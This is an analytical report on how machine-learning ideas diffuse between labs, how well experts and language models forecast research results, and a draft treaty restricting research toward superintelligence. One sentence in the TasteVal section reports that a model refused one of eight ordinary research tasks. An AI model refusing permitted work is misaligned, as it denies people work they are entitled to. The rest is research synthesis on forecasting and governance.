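In his notes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen grades some of his own forecasts from 2022. He calls the one about cautious companies his "most important wrong prediction". He considers it largely true that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables, and unproven that large vision models would resist deliberately misleading images. He probably grades himself too generously on mixture-of-experts. He had doubted that a router choosing among experts was the right approach, and he now says it wasn't,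 but Kimi K2 still uses a router to pick 8 of 384 experts for each token.

These researchers are well known partly because they were right, so even a complete list of their forecasts would overstate how well researchers in general predict progress. Geoffrey Hinton backed neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them, but he later also backed capsule networks, which have not been widely adopted.

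## How fast ideas spread once recognized

Once a developer has shown publicly that an idea works, competitors no longer need foresight to pursue it. How much time they need depends on what they already have.

### Two lags for six ideas

The table gives the recognition lag and the diffusion lag separately, in calendar months. The recognition lag ends when a capable developer acts on an idea's wider significance. The diffusion lag starts then and ends when a prominent later user adopts the idea. That user may not have been the first, so the true diffusion lag could be shorter.

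| Idea | Recognition: start and end | Months | Diffusion: start and end | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Translation paper, September 2014, to the transformer, June 2017 | 33 | The transformer to OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | 12 |
| Transformer | Transformer paper, June 2017, to GPT, June 2018 | 12 | GPT to Google's BERT, October 2018 | 4 |
| GPT-3-style scaling | Baidu's scaling paper, December 2017, to GPT-3, May 2020 | 29 | GPT-3 to DeepMind's Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 |
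| Chinchilla's split of parameters and data | DeepMind's paper and model, both March 2022 | 0 | Chinchilla to Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Original paper, April 2021, to EleutherAI's GPT-J, June 2021 | 2 | GPT-J to Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | STaR, March 2022, to o1-preview, September 2024 | 30 | o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |

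Rotary position embeddings, the newer way of marking word positions that Gundlach and colleagues tested, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the word's position. If the angle grows by θ per word, words at positions 3 and 7 get rotations of 3θ and 7θ, and position affects their dot product only through the difference, 4θ. Anyone with a working transformer could swap in this method and compare the loss, and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, did so almost at once.

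DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was also easy to accept, because the company published it with a model that outperformed a much larger one. For the four slower ideas, someone had to use them for a new purpose, pay for a far larger training run, or wait for a better base model.

The recognition lags depend heavily on which paper is chosen as the starting point. Counting from OpenAI's January 2020 paper cuts the lag for scaling from 29 months to 4, and counting from the February 2024 GRPO paper cuts the lag for reasoning from 30 months to 7. The diffusion lags are less sensitive to this choice because a public demonstration has a clear date. Typical recognition lags may well be longer than these, since all six ideas succeeded and ideas not yet recognized have no lag to measure.

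### Who matched GPT-3

The most detailed study of diffusion is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), in which Ben Cottier traced how other developers obtained models like GPT-3. He counted any dense model that its developer had trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP. These are some of the main ones:

| Model | Developer | Date | Who could get the trained model |
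|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | Nobody outside |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | Anyone |

DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3 was published. But Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that the team had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". OPT-175B, the first successful model from a team that had explicitly set out to copy GPT-3, took 23 months. EleutherAI also tried to copy GPT-3, but couldn't get enough chips and stopped at 20 billion parameters.

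Cottier found that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but hadn't recognized how useful it would be or how predictably scaling would improve it. This largely explains their delay, and OpenAI's publication showed them what they had missed. Most other developers could read about GPT-3 but couldn't afford to build a similar model. Their main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models with billions of parameters.

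| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for much of the fall in cost. Published methods and free software also made large training runs easier. Cottier ranked publicity first among the things that sped up diffusion. If OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3 and its scaling laws, he thought another developer would have found one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

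These estimates come from one researcher, Cottier, who warned that many of them could be off by a large factor. The 23-month figure also counts Meta's OPT-175B as a successful replication. After readers objected that the model was worse in practice than its benchmark scores suggested, Cottier said he probably wouldn't count it if he were starting again.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model, called R1-Lite, on its website 69 days later, in November. It released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, and let anyone download the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Interconnects AI notes that DeepSeek turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

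DeepSeek was able to release R1 four months after o1-preview because it already had most of the parts for this kind of training when OpenAI showed what they could do together. It had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, and it released V3, whose base model R1 is built on, 25 days before R1. DeepMind had been in a similar position in 2020.

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but it disclosed in its announcement that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, so competitors knew where to use their compute. In the same week that DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. The timing fits the idea that o1 set off several projects at once, though both companies might have built these models anyway.

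Whether R1 fully caught up depends on the test. On the 2024 AIME, it beat the single-attempt score OpenAI had announced for o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but one that didn't fully catch up. On the same benchmark, an open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

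### How far open models trail

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. They measured the gap for each day with an index that combines many benchmarks, by finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

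The word "significantly" makes this a lenient test. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Edwards and Emberson resampled them many times and recalculated the index. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. By that stricter standard, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

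Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The later figure covers only five months, which is too short to show that the lag is growing. Both estimates probably understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models. The lag can also be longer in specific fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models have matched.

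The lag between models is only a proxy for how fast an idea spreads. A model's score reflects its compute, its data and dozens of methods, so a developer may adopt an idea at once and still trail because it lacks chips, or catch up by some other route. Open models also don't show when closed competitors adopted the idea, which may have been months earlier. A release can also come long after the work, so dating DeepMind's grasp of scaling by the Gopher paper would put it a year too late.

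### Channels that still work

Ideas spread mainly through papers and code when Google published the transformer. In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models, and they have. Much of the public information about large-scale training now comes from companies that are catching up. DeepSeek published both GRPO and its recipe for R1, and leading laboratories can use such methods as easily as anyone else. How much these companies publish depends on business decisions that change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as one reason, while Alibaba has recently moved toward closed releases.

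Employees carry methods with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, and many in the other direction. It is hard to say how much knowledge spreads this way, because neither employer has much reason to publish what a researcher brought along.

If a team is close to achieving a result, knowing that it is possible may be enough for the team to succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners broke soon after the first one did. It cites the reasoning models that followed o1. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Keeping the method secret doesn't prevent this unless the company also hides the result, and a company that wants customers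 has to show them what its model can do.

The fourth channel is to train a model on another model's outputs, which developers loosely call distillation. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, using R1's solutions to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA, a set of hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
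| Trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

This took roughly 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026, American AI companies were asking Washington to regulate the practice.

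Distillation can spread a capability without spreading the idea behind it. A company could train a model on R1's solutions without understanding GRPO, but it would need new solutions each time R1 improved. Distillation also doesn't explain every success. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without any worked solutions. Interconnects AI argues that copying from American models contributed relatively little, at most, to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which, when it came out in 2026, ranked third on a widely used index of model performance.

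### What slows the followers

Even a company that learned a competitor's whole method on the day of release would need time to use it. Epoch AI gives three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving its own models. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if they could copy their competitors' methods.

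Compute remains the largest obstacle to matching the best models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can offset part of a tenfold disadvantage but probably not all of it. An individual idea can still spread despite such a gap. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 perhaps ten times that, though the o1 figure is speculative.

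Engineering skill matters most to small teams. Cottier estimated that a lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model by two months but Meta's OPT-175B by only two weeks. He thought that with $10 million for compute, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022. With $2 million, he thought only the three to seven best laboratories could have done it, because they would waste less on failed runs.

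Secrecy works best before outsiders know there is something to copy. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. He believed both delays slowed other developers significantly. Keeping the details secret after a public launch seems to achieve less. Cottier estimated that publishing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves an imitator only about 8% of the compute, and keeping o1's details secret gained OpenAI a few months at most.

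### From demonstration to wide availability

In 2025 and 2026, anyone could usually download a model about as capable as a leading closed one within four to seven months of the closed model's release. Running such a model may still take a rack of expensive chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. A few years before, outside researchers waited 23 months for a rough equivalent of GPT-3.

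The wait can be shorter for a single idea than for a whole model, as DeepSeek's November preview shows. But all these periods start with a public demonstration. The developer may already have known for months, and outsiders can rarely find out how long.

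## Can experts or AI systems predict results before the experiment?

Predicting a result means judging an idea before anyone has shown that it works. Researchers have begun to measure how well people and language models make related judgments: which of two ideas will score higher, how much a change will help, which experiment to run next, and which of two papers others will cite more. These are different skills, so doing well at one doesn't show ability in the others.

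### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from conference papers. Each of the 1,585 questions describes two methods from the same paper and the benchmarks used to compare them, but leaves out the results. The correct answer is the method that won on more benchmarks. At least one method in each pair came out after June 1, 2024, the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 training data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers for related findings.

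For comparison, they recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. Each spent about nine minutes on a pair.

| Judge | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
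| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, and the system was right for 29. With so few pairs, the experts' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%, and the size of the system's lead is also uncertain. The result is still decent evidence that specialists find this hard.

The scoring was also stricter for the models. Wen and colleagues gave them each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% doesn't mean it was choosing at random, although the paper compares such results to random guessing.

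Authors tend to publish methods that beat their baselines, so a system could score well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy was similar whether the newer idea won or lost. They also had a language model suggest 289 other features that might indicate the winner, such as heavier mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature was stronger in the winning idea and 68.5% where it was stronger in the losing one. Such cues seem to explain some of the system's success, but not most of it.

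The unpublished ideas are the cleanest test, because nothing about them was online and nobody had selected them for their results. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system got 21 of 33 right. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

### Predicting how much a change will help

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked for predictions of the size of the win as well as the winner. They started with working programs for eight old contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three language models proposed changes to the programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look sensible but lower it. Each change ran once, for at most 15 minutes, and 269 gave usable results.

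Five models then received the program, its score and the proposed change, including the code, and predicted the new score. To compare results across contests, the researchers divided each score change by the standard deviation of all score changes in that contest.

They plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line to the points. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for. It would be 1 if every point lay on the line and 0 if predictions and outcomes were unrelated. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is one unit larger. The last column below is calculated from R² and the slope.

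| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

All the slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Part of this underestimation is ordinary caution, because a forecaster who can't fully separate good ideas from bad ones should keep predictions close to the average. If Opus 5.5's predictions had been the right size on average, its slope would have equalled its R² of 0.49. Random variation between training runs also lowers the slope.

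An assessor has the forecast and not the outcome, and so needs the slope in the other direction:

actual change per unit predicted = R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. Its forecasts were typically too high, but they were usually too low for ideas that turned out to be exceptional.

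The direction of an effect was easier to predict than its size, especially for changes that made a clear difference. Some predictions were still far off. GPT-6 Astra, asked to make the dog-breed program worse, proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameters. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.39 on dog breeds, compared with 0.94 on detecting abusive comments.

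Even imperfect forecasts help in choosing which experiments to run. If predictions and outcomes are normally distributed, the idea a model ranks first will, on average, achieve √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea. For Opus 5.5, √R² is about 70%.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently a model or a person uses experiments. The participant describes an experiment, a fixed model (Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code and reports the results, and the participant decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-center chip) or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models.

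Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. The score is a ratio of experimental compute:

multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed for the same result

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers differ greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight.

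A high multiplier isn't evidence of good advance judgment. A participant with little foresight could do very well by learning quickly from failed ideas and changing course. A regulator deciding whether a project may start can't do this, because there are no results yet.

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a test that is closer to forecasting. They gave models the description of an experiment, along with at least two earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and asked for its score. The test used 1,173 experiments from four tasks. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, while random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

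### Predicting which paper gets more citations

In Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the judge is a language model that sees the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers from the same field and period. The researchers trained it on 720,341 such pairs published through 2024, using GRPO to reward it for picking the paper with more citations. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, an answer had to be correct in both orders. These are the results for a model with 30 billion parameters:

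| Test papers | Citation training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | All fields | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics | Computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics | Computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Economics, statistics and others | Computer science only | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Biology preprints | All fields above, but no biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

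Training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025. These papers came out after the original model's release, so memory of the answers doesn't explain the result for later years. Training also helped in other fields, but only modestly, because the model was already fairly good at them.

The pairs were easier to judge than most real choices. In the 2025 test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 12 citations, or at least 32 in computer science and physics. The judge also read abstracts of finished papers, which often state the results. The researchers counted citations in July 2026, roughly 7 to 19 months after publication. Some papers become influential only later, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and the 2003 paper on the neural language model was one of them.

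### A perfect forecast of the wrong result

A system that could answer every question of the kind Wen and colleagues posed could still miss an idea's importance. In 2014 it would have predicted that attention would raise a translation network's score by 9 BLEU points, and an assessor would have correctly concluded that attention was good for translation. It would also have correctly predicted that the vision transformer would do worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, and that writing out steps would lower small language models' arithmetic scores. Both predictions would have counted against ideas that later mattered a great deal.

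Predicting the eventual value of such ideas would also require predicting their complements, and none of the four studies tested whether forecasters can do that.

The ideas in these studies were also more ordinary. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of the human experts' submissions. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

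Almost every serious project aims at some improvement, and most improvements are small. To find the few large ones, an assessor has to predict size as well as direction, and the models predicted size worst.

There is some reason to expect AI predictions to improve. GPT-4.1 reached 77% after the same training that brought the older GPT-3.5 only to 53.7%, and more reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. But these gains are on short-term questions, and only a test on ideas whose long-term outcomes are known could show whether they carry over to long-term predictions.

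### What a historical backtest would need

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past cases as if their outcomes were unknown. A backtest on machine learning before 2017 would need a broad sample of projects, including rejected and forgotten papers, because a list of famous ideas can't be used to measure false alarms. The sample would also have to be large. If it contained 10 important ideas and the method identified 7, the 95% confidence interval for the true share it identifies would run from about 35% to 93%. Researchers could add more of the known important ideas, provided they corrected for this when estimating false alarms.

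They would then need to rewrite each paper as a proposal, leaving out its results and any terms that came into use later. Fan, Wang and colleagues did this for quantum research in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026). They reduced past work to a problem, a method, an evaluation plan, expected contributions and risks, and checked that the guidance their system learned from later outcomes didn't reveal those outcomes. They didn't try to control what the underlying language model had already learned.

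The outcome to predict should be capability significance, defined in advance by a measure such as compute-equivalent gain at several scales or use in leading open models after two, five and ten years. A system trained on past outcomes could use only those known when the proposal appeared. To predict a 2014 proposal's effect after ten years, it would have to learn from projects that began by 2004. Reviews written at the time could serve as the human comparison, but today's experts couldn't, since they know what happened to attention.

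A current language model has also been trained on text that reports the results, and removing names from the project descriptions won't help much. Anyone who has read about transformers will recognize a description of a softmax-weighted average. Excluding every project the model can identify would remove most of the important ones.

A simple way to try to keep a model from using its knowledge of later results is to tell it to ignore them. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the model a cutoff date and tells it to assume that it never learned anything later, however obvious. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests such instructions with nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and finds that they don't work. If they did, a model would do equally well on questions resolved before and after its training data ended.

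Testing a model only on events after its training data ended is safer, but ideas that recent have no ten-year record. Developers' stated end dates for training data are also unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that responded that it had no information from November 2023 onward, but gave information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that month when the prompt changed. The paper recommends using the model's release date as the firm cutoff.

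The most convincing control would be a model trained only on text from before the projects began. Such models exist for much earlier periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Keeping later text out is difficult, and Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a check for such leaks, which involves asking a model about 2,344 dated events and counting its correct answers about those after the cutoff.

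A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date may also be weaker than a commercial model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were the best at assigning high probability to answers that fit the period, but couldn't match commercial models when they had to write answers. If a model trained on text from before 2014 didn't predict that the attention mechanism would be important, researchers would have to work out whether this was unforeseeable or the model was too weak. Testing the model on ordinary results from 2014 would help them tell which explanation was right.

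Nobody seems to have published a backtest of this kind for machine learning. The nearest attempt is MIT's DELPHI system, which was built for biotechnology. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research*, DELPHI analyzed almost 1.7 million papers and identified 19 of 20 seminal breakthroughs in a blinded test. But its 29 features include citations, authors and journals, so it judges papers after publication. MIT News reports that the signal sometimes appeared within the first year. That could help people recognize a published idea sooner, but it doesn't help anyone judge a proposal.

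Researchers could avoid leaked outcomes by recording forecasts for today's proposals and waiting for the results. For an idea that develops as slowly as the neural language model did, they would need to wait about ten years.

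## Judging research before it is done: rules tested on past cases

Some people want governments to decide which AI research projects may start, because they think the wrong project could help somebody build an AI system that nobody can control. Regulators would have to make these decisions without waiting ten years to see whether their forecasts were right. The most detailed proposal is the international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

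### What the draft agreement restricts

The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute required
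- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

The first item on the list requires judging how significant research will be for capabilities before it is done, but the draft doesn't give a number for "significantly" or "dramatically". It leaves such questions to a division of the agreement's technical body, which would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it.

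The division could propose moving these boundaries. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move them at once for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either government could therefore keep a newly recognized idea legal by refusing to agree. A sister draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives this power to a council of 15 countries that would decide most matters by majority.

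The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². It restricts research because better algorithms would weaken these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10²² FLOP could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year, and at the fastest rate the same change would take about 13 months. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

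### Reviewing plans, papers and training code

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying such restrictions, but leaves open which research to restrict. One of the 28 is to require the organizations and researchers most likely to break the rules to register their plans before they start. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, and would also give deliberate violators less of an excuse. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review some research this way. Scher acknowledges that "predicting downstream effects of research is inherently difficult."

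Under pre-publication review, the same people would submit their results before releasing them. American law on nuclear secrets and on patents with military uses provides a precedent. A reviewer who sees results has much better evidence than one who sees only a plan, but by then the researchers already know what they found.

Inspectors could also read the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for new methods. Under a version of this in the draft agreement, any run above 10²² FLOP could use only whitelisted techniques. Inspectors would then have to judge whether a method is new, which is much easier than judging whether it will matter.

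### Four tests on six ideas

The table applies four simple tests to ideas whose importance became clear later. An assessor could flag a project if its proposal promises a large gain in general AI capabilities, if it falls in a restricted subject area, if it includes a training run above 10²² FLOP, or if its first results show a large gain in those capabilities. Few formal proposals are public, so the table uses each paper's stated aim instead, except for the transformer, whose team wrote a design document.

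| Idea | Stated impact | Subject area | Compute | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | No. It aimed to translate long sentences | Only under a broad rule, because translation is a specific application | No. The longest run took under 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Unclear. The gain was large, but only in translation |
| Adam, 2014 | No. It aimed to make training more efficient | Only under a broad rule, because general-purpose systems didn't exist | No. The test networks were small | No. It barely helped on images |
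| Transformer, 2017 | Possibly. The design document's title mentioned "Various Tasks" | Only under a broad rule, as for attention | No. All runs together took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Not at first, when it tied with older designs. Possibly after Shazeer's rewrite |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Probably not. A plan to measure loss promises no new method | Only if the rule covers measurement | No. A standard run of the largest models took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Yes. The results favored much larger models |
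| Chain-of-thought, 2022 | Possibly. It aimed at better answers to many kinds of problem | Unclear, because it changes how people use a model | No. It needed no training | Yes with the largest models, no with small ones |
| GRPO, 2024 | No. It saved memory while training a mathematics model | Probably, as a training method for language models | No, for the reinforcement learning itself | No. It added about five points |

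The entries benefit from hindsight, since whoever fills in the table already knows which six ideas to look for. Even so, the rule of judging research by its stated impact does badly. It would also have flagged capsule networks, whose inventors were openly ambitious, and applicants would soon learn to describe their projects modestly.

The result of the subject-area test depends almost entirely on how broad the rule is. A narrow reading of Article VIII would probably have exempted both attention and the transformer as translation research. A rule covering every new network design, training method and prompting technique would have applied to five of the six before any experiment was run, but also to most of the harmless work in the field, including the many normalization methods that were never widely adopted and the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks that scientists use to model sand.

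The draft could be read as either allowing or prohibiting research on chain-of-thought prompting. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, and gives prompting as an example. But the commentary on Article VIII includes better algorithms for running models in the research to prohibit.

The compute test flags none of the six. With DeepSeekMath's settings, generating, scoring and training on solutions with GRPO took at most about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per question, so the run would have needed about 1.8 million questions to reach 10²² FLOP. Training the mathematics model beforehand may have exceeded that threshold, but it didn't use GRPO. The test would mostly flag large runs of familiar methods, including harmless ones, so the draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

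Reviewing first results works best for scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting, where the experiment showed a large effect. It would also have flagged the optimizers whose large reported gains came from poorly tuned comparisons. But by the time of the review, the researchers already know what they have found. To address this, the draft calls for each country to set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries".

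### How little compute new methods needed

The six ideas needed little compute, which isn't unusual. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. The last column below gives the number of H100 chips that would match that speed.

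| Innovation | Total compute, FLOP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla's scaling laws | 1.05 × 10²³ | not reported |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | negligible | 51 |

About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Capping total compute at the level used to train GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

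The draft agreement's limits are looser still. By Barnett's figures, the experiments in each of the 36 papers used less than 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and those in 24 of the papers used less than 10²². Hardware figures exist for only 23 of the innovations, and 15 of those needed no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the most the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so establishing each method took more compute than they show. But researchers with fewer chips might have managed with smaller experiments. The catalogue covers only pretraining, so it omits chain-of-thought prompting and GRPO. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap could then slow research more than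 it would have in the past.

### Ten consequential projects in ten thousand

The earlier example of a screening panel assumed that 1 proposal in 100 would matter greatly. If the figure is 1 in 1,000, an even larger share of the proposals that equally good assessors flag will be false alarms. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 proposals, 10 of which would turn out to be consequential, and its assessors flag 80% of those 10 and 20% of the rest. These rates are invented, and no study has shown that anyone can achieve them on proposals.

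| | Consequential | Not consequential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,998 | 2,006 |
| Cleared | 2 | 7,992 | 7,994 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 2,006 flags are correct, or about 0.4%. For half of the flags to be correct, the assessors could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 ordinary projects, an error rate of 0.08%. A second, independent review with the same accuracy would cut the flags to about 406, but on average it would miss 1.6 of the 8 consequential projects the first review caught. In practice accuracy would probably be worse, because two panels that read the same modest proposal are likely to make the same mistake.

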